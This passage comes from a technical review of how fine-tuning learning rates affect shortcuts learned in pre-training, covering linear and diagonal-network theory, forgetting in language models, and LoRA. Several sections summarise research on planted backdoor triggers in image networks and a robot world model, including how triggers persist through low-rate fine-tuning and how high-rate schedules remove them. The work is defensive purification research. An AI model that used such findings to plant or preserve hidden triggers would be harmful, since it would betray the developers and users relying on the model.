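The weights (1, 0) use only the core feature, and (0, 1) only the cue. Every mixture of the two has a + b = 1, so the loss is zero all along the line between them. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that linear models are an exception of this kind, but they expect such cases to be rare in practice.

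Another claim in the paper is that two networks with different rules can always be joined by a path of low loss, though not necessarily a straight one, if the networks are large enough. A critic on an online forum argued that the proof fails because it relies on an earlier theorem that assumes a network of the minimum necessary size has only one solution, apart from swaps of neurons. That assumption would rule out the different solutions that the claim is about. The critic later concluded that a second theorem cited in the paper does prove the claim, but only for networks with a layer of at least two neurons per training example. For the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, that layer would need at least 100,000 neurons.

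This criticism does not affect the learning-rate results, which concern straight lines and come from experiments that do not depend on the proposition. Lubana and colleagues also searched directly for low-loss curved paths between networks with different rules and found them, which supports the claim for the networks they tested even without the proof. The conjecture led them to a repair method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which is designed to push a network across a barrier.

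### Removing planted triggers with higher rates

Security researchers have tested a wider range of rates because they want to clean networks that may contain planted triggers. Sha and colleagues took image networks that had learned a trigger from 10% of their training pictures and fine-tuned them on the same data without the trigger. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the attack success rate was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001, it fell gradually over that period. At 0.1, the trigger stopped working within one epoch. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell as the rate rose.

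The paper is unclear about how these rates compare with the pre-training rate. It lists a pre-training rate of 0.001 in its training description, but its discussion of this experiment describes the small rate as the same as in pre-training, which would make the pre-training rate 0.0001. Either way, the rates that removed the trigger were at least as high as the pre-training rate, and the one that removed it quickly was at least 100 times higher, so none of them was small by the usual definition.

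How high the rate needs to be also depends on the trigger and the task. After 100 epochs of conventional fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, one trigger still had a success rate of 97.8%. But when Sha and colleagues planted a trigger in a network and then fine-tuned the network on a different dataset, ordinary rates were often much better at removing the trigger. In one case, its success rate was 99.8% when they trained only a new classifier on top of the network, and 12.7% after one epoch of training the whole network. This may be because learning a new task changes the network more than further training on familiar pictures does.

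Sha and colleagues designed a schedule called super-fine-tuning, which alternates between high learning rates, meant to disrupt the trigger, and low ones, meant to recover accuracy on ordinary pictures. The rate climbs steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1, falls back to 0.0003, then repeats the cycle. After about ten epochs, the peak drops to 0.001 for the rest of training. This schedule cut the success rate of the persistent CIFAR-10 trigger to about 8%, with 93.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures.

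The schedule needs enough data to work. With a fifth of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures, it reduced the same trigger's success rate to 4.4%, but with a tenth of them the success rate stayed at 95.4%. A higher learning rate can partly make up for a lack of data. Raising the peak from 0.1 to 0.3 removed nearly all the triggers even with a tenth of the pictures, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 88.1%.

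Even then, the trigger may leave a trace that speeds up relearning. Sha and colleagues saw this even when only 1% of the pictures carried the trigger. A clean network took 15 epochs to reach a success rate of 81.9%, while repaired networks passed that level in three to six. Super-fine-tuning seems to leave less of a trace than some other repairs. With the trigger in 0.1% of the pictures, a network repaired this way had a success rate of 2.3% after three epochs of retraining, compared with 76.3% for one repaired by a competing method.

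Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, studied networks that developers update repeatedly as their data change. They trained networks on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 pictures with a trigger, then fine-tuned them repeatedly on clean pictures. With each update, they rotated the digits by four degrees or slightly shifted the hue of the CIFAR-10 pictures. They measured how many updates it took for the trigger's attack success rate to fall to 50% or below.

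Triggers gradually faded at the default rate of 0.01. When Li and colleagues raised the rate from 0.005 to 0.5, the number of updates that triggers survived fell to zero for all three kinds. But after 15 updates at the highest rate, accuracy had dropped from 99% to 91% on digits and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10.

They avoided most of this damage with a schedule that raised the learning rate linearly from zero to as much as 0.5, then lowered it back to zero. In most cases a single update removed the trigger, and accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on digits and 91% on CIFAR-10. One period at a high rate can therefore be enough if the rate then falls slowly, without the repeated cycles that Sha and colleagues used.

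Li and colleagues found that training for more epochs was not a good substitute for a larger learning rate, because it took more compute and did not reliably remove triggers. In these networks, many small steps worked less well than a few large ones. This suggests that the total distance the weights move is not all that matters, and that large steps change internal features in a way that small steps do not.

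Two of their other findings are relevant to shortcuts from pre-training. Triggers learned in the initial training usually lasted longer than triggers learned during a later update. Triggers also disappeared faster when the data changed more between updates, which fits the success of ordinary fine-tuning on new tasks.

### A theory of trigger removal

Li and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning on clean data for long enough removes a trigger, and they estimated how long this takes. Their proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. Such a loss has a single lowest point, which training reaches wherever it starts.

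Let α be the share of the original training data that contained the trigger. The number of steps needed to bring the weights within a distance ε of the clean solution is

αγₚ / (ε(ασₚ + (1 − α)σ_b))

Here σₚ and σ_b are the smallest curvatures of the loss on triggered and clean data, and γₚ is the largest curvature of the loss on triggered data. If the two smallest curvatures are equal, the number of steps is proportional to α, so a trigger in 10% of the data takes ten times as many steps to remove as one in 1%. The theorem uses a learning rate of 1/(σ_b t) at step t, which starts high and shrinks. Li and colleagues say this rate gives the fastest convergence and inspired their schedule.

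However, the assumption of strong convexity leaves out the main difficulty with cue-free data. In the two-weight model, the loss without the cue is ½(a − 1)², whatever the value of the cue weight b. This loss has no unique minimum, so the theorem does not apply. Weight decay would add only very slight curvature along b. The theorem describes how quickly a trigger disappears when the training objective penalizes it, but does not explain why fine-tuning on cue-free data can remove a trigger from a deep network.

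### How often the cue appeared in pre-training

The theory also predicts that triggers should be harder to remove if they were more common in the original training data. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, this was true only up to a point. As the share of triggered pictures rose from zero, triggers at first survived more updates, but beyond a certain share they survived fewer, and eventually none.

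Min, Qin and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023). They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of trigger, mostly with an initial learning rate of 0.1. They then fine-tuned the networks on a small set of clean pictures at rates of 0.01 to 0.03, looking for settings that kept accuracy on ordinary pictures at around 92%.

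Fine-tuning worked well when at least 10% of the training pictures had contained the trigger. Retraining only the last layer was enough to bring the attack success rate below 5%. When 5% or fewer had contained it, both methods mostly failed. When the trigger had been in 1% or 0.5% of the pictures, full fine-tuning reduced the average success rate only from 89.9% to 74.4%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 94.7% to 92.6%. The results varied a lot between triggers. At 1%, the success rate fell from 100% to 99.8% for one trigger and from 79.5% to 30.2% for another.

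Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks store the trigger. In their two-dimensional plots of the networks' internal features, triggered pictures formed a separate cluster when the trigger had been common, and the last layer could easily learn to treat that cluster differently. When the trigger had been rare, triggered pictures were mixed in with ordinary pictures of the attacker's chosen class. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, but last-layer training failed when the trigger had been rare, which supports this explanation.

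This makes Sha and colleagues' results look less general, because the triggers they removed all appeared in 10% of the training pictures. High rates may still work against rare triggers. Min and colleagues used rates well below the initial pre-training rate and ruled out settings that reduced accuracy too much. Li and colleagues' rise-and-fall schedule, which peaked at 0.5, worked across the range of trigger shares they tried.

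The box experiments gave a similar result, with the medium rate weakening the CIFAR-10 shortcut most when boxes had been most common in the pre-training data. So the shortcuts that pre-training data support most strongly are not necessarily the hardest to remove. The two cases may have different explanations, though. The box network probably changed because it had learned less about the objects, while the networks with common triggers had learned the objects well and stored the trigger separately.

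### When the rate is high enough to cause damage

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning on world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change after an action. A controller, the program that chooses the actions, can learn by practising on these predictions. In one experiment, a controller for a simulated walking robot learned from a world model with a planted fault. The robot walked normally until a trigger appeared in its camera view, and then it failed.

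Riaño and colleagues fine-tuned the faulty world model on clean data at three learning rates and trained a new controller on each resulting model. They did the same with a world model that had no fault, to see how much damage the fine-tuning itself caused. The table shows the controllers' scores, where higher is better.

| Clean data | Rate | Faulty model, no trigger | Faulty model, trigger | Fault-free model, no trigger | Fault-free model, trigger |
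|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |
| Limited | 0.0001 | 964 | 49 | 957 | 954 |
| Limited | 0.001 | 959 | 120 | 891 | 865 |
| Limited | 0.003 | 52 | 59 | 51 | 43 |

At a learning rate of 0.0001, the fine-tuned model performed very well in ordinary use, but the trigger still made the robot fail. The fault-free model scored almost the same with and without the trigger, so the trigger was not simply confusing the camera. At 0.001, ordinary performance fell with the full data, and the fault remained.

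At a learning rate of 0.003, the gap between the two conditions disappeared. With limited data, this was only because the robot could no longer walk properly in either. With the full data, the formerly faulty model kept about two-thirds of its score, but the same fine-tuning ruined the fault-free model. This difference is strange and suggests that results at this rate are unstable, so the score of 648 is a poor guide to what a developer could expect.

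A small gap can mean either that the fault has gone or that the whole model has broken, and the fault-free control helps distinguish the two. The experiment varied only the learning rate and the amount of data, so it did not test whether a schedule that ends at a low rate would recover performance here, as it did in the image networks.

### Do planted triggers behave like natural shortcuts?

None of these experiments varied the learning rate while studying a natural cue, such as snow behind a ptarmigan. But planted triggers resemble natural cues in that a network can use either instead of the intended rule, and the experiments with people, faces and chain-like patterns showed that natural cues can also survive fine-tuning.

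But a trigger usually comes with wrong labels. A picture of a ship with the trigger might be labelled "aeroplane", so the network has to learn both what ships look like and an exception. Removing the exception leaves a good classifier. A natural cue normally agrees with the right answer, so the network may rely on the background and never learn to recognise the bird properly. Fine-tuning then has to teach the core feature as well as weaken the cue. The coloured boxes are closer to natural shortcuts in this respect, because their pictures were labelled correctly.

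Triggers are also useless for anything else, so the network loses nothing useful if a large step destroys its ability to detect them. But the features that detect snow may also help it recognise polar bears, skis or white feathers, so destroying them could reduce accuracy more. Min and colleagues found that triggers were hardest to remove when their features were mixed with those of ordinary pictures. Natural cues seem likely to be mixed in this way, so high learning rates may work less well on natural shortcuts than the best results on triggers suggest.

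On the other hand, natural cues usually appear in clean data, while a trigger never does. Every photograph has a background, and a new dataset will often contain at least a few birds in unusual places. Ordinary fine-tuning data may therefore happen to include counterexamples to a natural shortcut, and then even a small learning rate can weaken it, given enough steps.

To test this directly, researchers could take a network known to rely on backgrounds and fine-tune copies of it at several learning rates, some on birds with blank backgrounds and others on birds with shuffled backgrounds. They could then change only the background in the test pictures to measure how much less each copy relied on it, and use ordinary photographs to measure how much accuracy each copy had lost.

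## Why do small steps preserve pre-trained features?

In the two-weight model, the learning rate affects how quickly fine-tuning reaches a solution but not which solution it reaches. The model therefore can't explain why image networks kept shortcuts at small learning rates and lost them at large ones. A slightly richer model, in which each feature's weight is the product of two numbers, comes closer to explaining this. It shows why fine-tuning reuses strong pre-trained features and how large steps can end at a different solution from small ones.

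### A model in which strong features learn faster

The output is still a weighted sum of features, but each feature now passes through two layers. The first layer multiplies it by u and the second by v, so its overall weight is

w = u × v

Theorists call this a diagonal linear network. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to w. By the chain rule, the gradient for u is gv and the gradient for v is gu. If the steps are very small, w therefore changes at the speed

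−g × (u² + v²)

A feature with u = v = 1 has a speed of 2 times the gradient, and one with u = v = 0.1 has a speed of 0.02 times the gradient. The first responds 100 times faster to the same error.

Suppose pre-training has left a cue with u = v = 1 and a core feature with u = v = 0.1, so their weights are 1 and 0.01. In the fine-tuning data, both still predict the label perfectly, but the correct output is now 2. Both features receive the same gradient, so both weights grow by the same percentage. The cue's weight rises to 1.98 and the core feature's to 0.0198, so the cue accounts for 99% of the total increase. In the two-weight model, both weights would have risen by the same amount.

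The same thing happens if the strong feature is the core feature, which is why pre-training helps when fine-tuning data are scarce. Fine-tuning builds on any feature that pre-training made strong, provided that feature helps on the new data.

Counterexamples still weaken the cue in this model, but more slowly as its weight shrinks. If the cue is random and the learning rate is 0.001, the weight takes about 500 steps to drop from 1 to 0.5, another 1,000 to reach 0.25 and another 2,000 to reach 0.125. Dropping from 1 to 0.01 takes about 50,000 steps, compared with about 4,600 in the two-weight model.

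If the cue is absent from the fine-tuning data, g is zero for that feature, so neither u nor v changes at any learning rate. The product model, like the two-weight model, therefore can't explain how large steps remove a shortcut on cue-free data. In a deep network, training on other inputs can change the response to the cue through shared weights, which the product model lacks.

### Lazy and rich training

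Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a closely related model exactly. One of their results is that the difference u² − v² stays constant throughout training if the steps are infinitely small. Writing d for this difference, the speed becomes

−g × √(d² + 4w²)

The size of d relative to w determines how the model learns. A feature with u = 5 and v = 0.2 has w = 1 and a d of about 25. Doubling its w raises the factor multiplying the gradient only from 25.0 to 25.3. A feature with u = v = 1 also has w = 1, but its d is 0, so doubling w doubles the factor from 2 to 4.

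The first case is an example of the lazy regime. A lazy network's output changes during training, but its internal features hardly do, so it behaves like a linear model built on the features it started with. In the rich regime, the features change too, and useful ones grow faster as they get stronger.

Kunin and colleagues tell the regimes apart in larger networks with a table called the neural tangent kernel. For each pair of training examples, it shows how much a small training step on one changes the output for the other. They measure the distance between the table before training and the table after. The distance is near 0 if the table's pattern has stayed the same and can rise to 1. Networks can fall anywhere between the two extremes.

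A lazy network that starts with a feature for snow will still have that feature after fine-tuning, although counterexamples can reduce its weight in the output.

The change from lazy to rich learning can be abrupt. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) trained networks on a series of tasks while varying a setting that controls how strongly they learn new features. The features changed very little until the setting reached a critical value, after which the change increased sharply. A similar threshold might explain why small and medium learning rates often gave similar results in Lubana and colleagues' experiments while large rates gave very different ones, although the setting varied in the 2025 study was not the learning rate itself.

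### What a larger step changes

With infinitely small steps, the learning rate only determines how long training takes. Real steps have a definite size, and in the product model this gradually erodes the difference that would otherwise stay constant. One step at learning rate η gives

new (u² − v²) = old (u² − v²) × (1 − η²g²)

With a gradient of 1, a step at a rate of 0.1 shrinks the difference by 1%, while a step at 0.001 shrinks it by 0.0001%. A hundred steps at 0.001 move the model about as far as one step at 0.1, but shrink the difference by only 0.01% in total. For the same distance travelled, the higher rate therefore pushes the model much further towards the rich regime. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory of this effect for SGD.

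The effect is strongest when training is close to unstable. Stability depends on the learning rate η and the sharpness s, which is the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction. Each step multiplies the displacement from the lowest point in that direction by 1 − ηs. The distance shrinks if s is below 2/η, but above that threshold each step overshoots the lowest point and lands further away on the other side. The threshold is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 2,000 at a rate of 0.001.

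In the product model with one feature, the sharpness at a solution is u² + v². At u = 5 and v = 0.2, it is about 25, so training can stay at that solution with a learning rate of 0.001 but not with 0.1. At the higher rate, the weights bounce back and forth, which shrinks the difference between u² and v² until they reach a flatter solution. The network gives the same output at both solutions but uses different weights to produce it.

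In many networks trained with ordinary gradient descent, sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. This is less certain for large language models, partly because they are trained with optimizers such as AdamW that adjust for curvature.

### Feature drift in language models

Rofin and colleagues compared learning rates to test whether language models show the same pattern. They fine-tuned OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3 on conversations with an assistant. Each run used a constant learning rate after a short warm-up. They hypothesised that low rates would keep the models in the lazy regime and that high rates would overwrite some pre-trained features.

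To measure this, they recorded each model's internal activity on the same text before and after fine-tuning. At a given layer, the activity for each word fragment is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. They found the k directions in which these points varied most, once for the original model and once for the fine-tuned one. They then calculated the k angles between the two sets of directions and took the average:

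mean principal angle = (1/k) × (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ)

Identical models have an angle of 0 degrees. If k is 2 and fine-tuning leaves one direction in place but rotates the other by 60 degrees out of the original plane, the mean angle is 30 degrees. Two sets of directions at right angles to each other have a mean angle of 90 degrees.

At any given training loss, models fine-tuned at higher learning rates had larger angles. In Gemma 3, the angles correlated almost perfectly with a second measure of drift, which used sparse autoencoders to break down the network's activity into many separate features.

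Rofin and colleagues explain the difference by looking at single steps. For each of the first 100 updates to OLMo 1, they measured the loss and the angle at points along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. On average, the loss was convex along this line, so each further bit of movement reduced it by less. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Larger steps therefore caused more drift per unit of loss reduction.

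The single-step argument does not guarantee that larger steps cause more total drift, because small steps also remove less loss for the same movement as training goes on. But large steps can overshoot. Consider a single weight w with loss ½w², where training starts at w = 1 and drift is the distance from that point. Small steps reach a loss of 0.125 at w = 0.5, with a drift of 0.5. A single step at a rate of 1.5 overshoots the minimum and lands at w = −0.5, where the loss is also 0.125 but the drift is 1.5. Without overshooting, the drift at equal loss would be the same at every rate in this example. The evidence that larger steps cause more total drift in language models therefore comes from the measured angles, not from the single-step argument alone.

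Most of the difference in results between learning rates appeared early in fine-tuning. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a single period at a high rate was often enough to remove a planted trigger, even though the rate then fell back to zero.

The angles are limited evidence about shortcuts because they summarise the main directions of a model's activity, and a shortcut may depend on a minor one. A large angle shows that fine-tuning changed the model's activity a lot, but not that it changed the model's response to any particular cue. Rofin and colleagues measured general abilities and did not test for shortcuts.

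### A simulation of forgetting

Rofin and colleagues' simulation with a diagonal linear network separates individual features more clearly. It had 100 features, some used only by the pre-trained model, some needed only for the new task, and some shared by both. There were fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights could fit the data perfectly. They fine-tuned the network to nearly zero loss with small and large steps.

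The network fitted the new task with small steps while staying closer to its pre-trained weights than it did with large steps. Large steps also made it lose much more of the features that only the pre-trained model had used. If one of those features had been a shortcut, the large steps would have weakened it.

But those features must still have been present in the fine-tuning inputs, or steps of any size would have left them unchanged. The simulation therefore corresponds to fine-tuning with too few counterexamples to determine every weight, not to fine-tuning on data without the cue. When there are too few counterexamples, a larger learning rate can partly compensate.

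### Why some models are easier to change

The same learning rate can be small for one model and large for another, because the stability threshold depends on sharpness. Rofin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training, using the same learning rate for each. The later copies were sharper, and each step rotated their features further. Increasing the sharpness had the same kind of effect as increasing the learning rate.

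They couldn't calculate sharpness directly for models of this size, so they added slight random noise to the weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In a language model with 14 million weights, small enough for them to calculate sharpness directly, the two measures rose and fell together.

Sharpness may rise in late pre-training because developers usually lower the learning rate then, which raises the 2/η threshold. SmolLM and Apertus were trained at a constant rate for most of pre-training, and their sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell, then increased dramatically. However, when Rofin and colleagues resumed SmolLM's pre-training for 2,000 steps, with and without lowering the rate, sharpness was similar in both runs and fell slightly. They suspect the runs were too short or the different training text affected the result, so it remains uncertain whether lowering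 the rate causes the rise.

They use this account to explain catastrophic overtraining, in which longer pre-training makes a model forget more during fine-tuning. Someone trying to remove a shortcut can therefore use the ratio of the fine-tuning rate to the pre-training rate only as a rough guide to how much the network will change. A sharp model may change considerably at a rate that looks low, but its useful features will change too.

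### The cost of using each feature

Many solutions usually fit the fine-tuning data. For diagonal networks trained with infinitely small steps, theorists can work out exactly which one fine-tuning will reach.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, prove that the network ends at the solution with the lowest total cost, which they calculate by adding up a cost for each feature. Giving a feature more weight costs more, but a feature that already had a large weight after pre-training is cheaper to use. In one limiting case, the cost of giving a feature the weight z is proportional to

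z² / |pre-trained weight|

In the earlier example, the cue has a pre-trained weight of 1 and the core feature has a pre-trained weight of 0.01. Suppose either can predict the new labels and their weights must add up to 1. The penalty is then 100 for using only the core feature and 1 for using only the cue. The solution with the smallest penalty gives the cue a weight of 0.99 and the core feature a weight of 0.01, so fine-tuning favours the cue even though the core feature fits the data equally well.

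The network's preference for pre-trained features is not always this strong. Anguita and colleagues identify four regimes, which differ in how strongly the network favours pre-trained features and how strongly it favours solutions that use few features.

| Regime | Advantage for pre-trained features | Preference for few features |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pre-training | Strong | None |
| Lazy, independent of pre-training | None | None |
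| Rich, independent of pre-training | None | Strong |
| Rich, dependent on pre-training | Partial | Partial |

They also prove that no network can have both preferences at full strength. In the two regimes that are independent of pre-training, an old shortcut has no advantage over the core feature, but no other pre-trained feature has an advantage either. The last regime is often the most useful, because the network can pick out the few pre-trained features that the new task needs. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) had earlier described a version of this regime, called nested feature selection. A network in this regime could drop a shortcut that is useless for the new task, but a shortcut that still predicts the label would be easy to select.

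In this theory, the regime depends on the size of the starting weights and how they are divided between layers, not on the learning rate. Anguita and colleagues tested its predictions on a ResNet that they pre-trained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two. Starting pre-training with smaller weights in the early layers generally improved accuracy after fine-tuning. They did not test whether this change also made shortcuts easier to remove.

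Their theory also assumes that the network's output starts at zero, which is similar to giving a pre-trained network a new final layer. In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) instead keep the pre-trained output, so a shortcut is still active when fine-tuning begins. They study the limit in which the two layers are almost perfectly balanced.

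In that limit, the main part of the penalty depends on the sign of each pre-trained weight but not its size. Giving a weight of z to a feature that pre-training did not use adds a penalty of |z|. For a feature that pre-training did use, the penalty is zero if the weight keeps its sign and 2|z| if the sign changes. If the old cue had a positive weight, the network can therefore give it a weight of 0.5 or 5 without penalty, while a new core feature adds the full |z|.

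As Declèves and colleagues point out, this cost treats useful inherited features and irrelevant ones in the same way, and gives the network no reason to drop the irrelevant ones. The data have to do this. In their theorem for data without noise, fine-tuning removes every irrelevant inherited feature if there are enough examples. The number required is at most proportional to

s + f + m log d

plus a small term for the desired level of confidence. Here s is the number of features that the new task needs, f is the number of irrelevant features inherited from pre-training, and m is the number of needed features that are missing or have the wrong sign. The total number of features is d.

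In this case, fine-tuning with very small steps can remove a shortcut completely. It works because the inputs are random and independent, so an irrelevant feature often contradicts the label. A real cue such as snow may be strongly correlated with other features, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

Noisy labels make irrelevant features harder to remove. Training until the network fits every example would also fit the noise, so Declèves and colleagues stop training early. Their theorem for this case guarantees that the network learns all the relevant features and adds no new irrelevant ones, but irrelevant features from pre-training may remain. They note that more data cannot, in general, remove this exception. Weighted Lasso can remove these features because it explicitly penalizes every feature, including inherited ones.

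### Large learning rates in ordinary training

Larger learning rates also appear to reduce reliance on shortcuts when networks are trained from scratch. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network on images in which an easy cue usually matched the label. In Colored MNIST, for example, the handwritten digit's colour matched its class in 97.5% of the training images. They trained most networks to 100% accuracy on the training images, then tested them on images in which colour no longer predicted the class.

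Higher learning rates generally gave higher test accuracy, up to the point where training broke down. Across rates from 0.001 to 0.25, a ResNet-18's test accuracy on Colored MNIST ranged from 68.3% to 91.5%. The effect was smaller in simpler networks: a fully connected network's accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 76.1% on the same task, and from 35.2% to 35.4% on a task that paired digits with photographs.

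Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Early in training, a network mostly follows the colour, so it gets the ordinary pictures right and the counterexamples wrong. Large steps quickly increase the weights, which makes all its answers more confident. This greatly reduces the loss on the correct answers and increases it on the wrong ones, so the counterexamples come to dominate the gradient.

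Suppose a two-class network classifies pictures by colour and scores the class it predicts 1 point higher than the other. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the loss is 1.31 for a wrong answer and 0.31 for a correct one. If colour indicates the wrong class in 2.5% of pictures, those pictures contribute about 10% of the total loss. If the network's scores become five times larger, the loss is 5.01 for a wrong answer and 0.007 for a correct one, and the same 2.5% of pictures contribute about 95% of the total.

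Most of the networks in these experiments started from random weights, so the results show how the learning rate affects which rule a network initially learns. They are not yet evidence that a large fine-tuning rate removes a shortcut learned during pre-training. The proposed mechanism also depends on counterexamples, where the cue points to the wrong answer. On data without the cue, the network makes no confident mistakes because of it, so the gradient does not specifically push the network to stop using it.

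Barsbey and colleagues started one kind of network, a Swin Transformer, from ImageNet weights and trained it on CelebA faces and on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst-classified group ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% as the learning rate varied between 0.0000001 and 0.0001. But the new training data contained both the cue and counterexamples to it, and they did not measure how much the network relied on the cue before this training. The improvement may therefore come from learning less of a new shortcut.

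### Do large steps remove shortcuts selectively?

None of this theory shows that large steps remove shortcuts while sparing useful features. In the product model, the update depends only on u, v and the gradient, so a shortcut and a core feature change in the same way if those values are the same for both. Likewise, in Rofin and colleagues' simulation, large steps weakened features because the new task did not need them, whether or not they would have been useful elsewhere.

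A second result by Barsbey and colleagues comes closest to an argument for selective removal. They divide an idealised network into a part that uses the core feature and a part that uses the cue, and show that when the network makes confident mistakes, nearly all of the gradient goes to the part that uses the cue. But they assume that the part that uses the core feature has already settled on a stable rule, and much of the selectivity comes from that assumption.

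Their experiments give this assumption some support. In a ResNet-18 trained on Colored MNIST at a high learning rate, nearly all the neurons that responded mainly to the digit after about ten updates still did so at the end, while many of those that responded mainly to colour had stopped doing so. That training set contained counterexamples throughout, so training could single out the neurons that used colour because colour sometimes contradicted the label. Cue-free data provides no such signal, so if a developer raises the learning rate on it, any damage to the shortcut is a side effect of changing the whole network.

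## If fine-tuning makes networks forget, why do shortcuts survive?

Fine-tuning often damages abilities that developers want to keep. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model on example answers, reduced scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. In one comparison, fine-tuning raised the share of correct mathematics answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model then failed to follow instructions for formatting them.

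This kind of catastrophic forgetting makes it seem puzzling that shortcuts survive. If fine-tuning erases what a network learned in pre-training, it should also erase the shortcuts the network learned there.

Fine-tuning can make a network forget useful abilities without removing its shortcuts. In the walking-robot experiment, the world model lost some useful ability but kept its fault when it was fine-tuned on the full data at the middle of the three learning rates.

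Shortcuts can survive because fine-tuning doesn't make a network forget everything equally. How much a network forgets depends strongly on the learning rate, and what it forgets depends partly on the new data. Some abilities that seem to disappear are still in the network, even though its answers no longer show them.

### How the learning rate limits forgetting

Lin and colleagues measured how steep the trade-off can be. They fine-tuned three language models, each with three or four billion weights, to calculate medical scores from patient notes. They averaged the models' results on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and coding.

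| Learning rate | Medical task | General abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| 0.000005 | 55.8% | 38.1% |

The higher rate added about 2 points on the medical task and lowered general ability by about 31 points. In some experiments the models still forgot something at the lower rate, and on some tasks they learned somewhat more at the higher rate. But a developer who saw only the medical and general-ability scores would choose the lower rate, and neither score would reveal a surviving shortcut.

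Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derived a limit on how much a network can forget in one step of SGD:

forgetting in one step ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of fine-tuning examples, and forgetting is the rise in loss on old tasks. C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The first term dominates when η is small. It arises because a step moves the weights by η times the gradient, and the size of the gradient is at most a constant times √L. The proof assumes that the inputs, the weights and the slopes of the network's activation functions are bounded.

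Suppose the learning rate stays at 0.00002. If the loss starts at 4, η√L is 0.00004 at first and falls to 0.00001 when the loss reaches 0.25. The limit is therefore about four times higher at the start, when the network fits the new data worst.

FINCH, a schedule by Prashant and colleagues, keeps this product roughly constant by dividing a base rate by the square root of the recent average loss. With a base rate of 0.00001, the learning rate is 0.000005 at a loss of 4 and 0.00002 at a loss of 0.25. A cap of 0.00005 stops the rate from growing too large as the loss approaches zero.

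They tested the schedule by teaching two language models facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows accuracy on questions about these invented authors and the average change in score, in percentage points, on four general tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general change | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
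| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small rate, ordinary schedule | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The evidence for FINCH comes mainly from these results, because the theorem gives only an upper limit and covers SGD, while the experiments used AdamW.

The small rate taught these models much less than standard fine-tuning did, but in Lin and colleagues' medical task it worked almost as well. The difference is probably due to the data. Lin and colleagues found that their models already predicted most of the words in the medical answers confidently, whereas the invented authors were entirely new to these models. This matters for shortcuts because a network may have to learn the core feature almost from nothing before it can stop relying on the cue.

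The limit also applies to shortcuts. The proof bounds the change in the probability of any answer to any input, so it covers a network's response to snow behind a ptarmigan. A learning rate low enough to guarantee little forgetting also guarantees that each step changes the shortcut very little.

Some methods for limiting forgetting may directly weaken the effect of counterexamples. When a network confidently follows a cue, a counterexample produces a high loss, and FINCH takes smaller steps when the recent loss is high. Lin and colleagues' method, token-adaptive loss reweighting, gives less weight to word fragments to which the model gives a low probability. In one version, the weight equals the probability p that the model gives to the correct fragment.

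Suppose 5% of the examples are counterexamples, and the model gives the correct answer a probability p of 0.05 on those and 0.95 on the rest. Training pushes up the correct answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the counterexamples normally supply half the total push. With the reweighting, they supply only 5%. Neither group of researchers tested its method on shortcuts, but this calculation suggests that a developer who adds counterexamples should be wary of combining them with such a method.

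### Low-rank adaptation

Many practitioners expect less forgetting from low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the pre-trained weights and learns a correction to each table of weights. The correction is the product of two narrow tables, so training adjusts far fewer numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a correction of rank 16, it adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over a range of learning rates and at several points in each run. On GPT-2, a small language model, for every LoRA result there was a fully fine-tuned model that forgot less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning also gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting when they trained Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights, on mathematics problems.

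An earlier study found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues reproduced that finding when they compared each method only at the learning rate where it learned most. When they included lower rates, full fine-tuning could also give up some learning to forget less, with a better tradeoff than LoRA.

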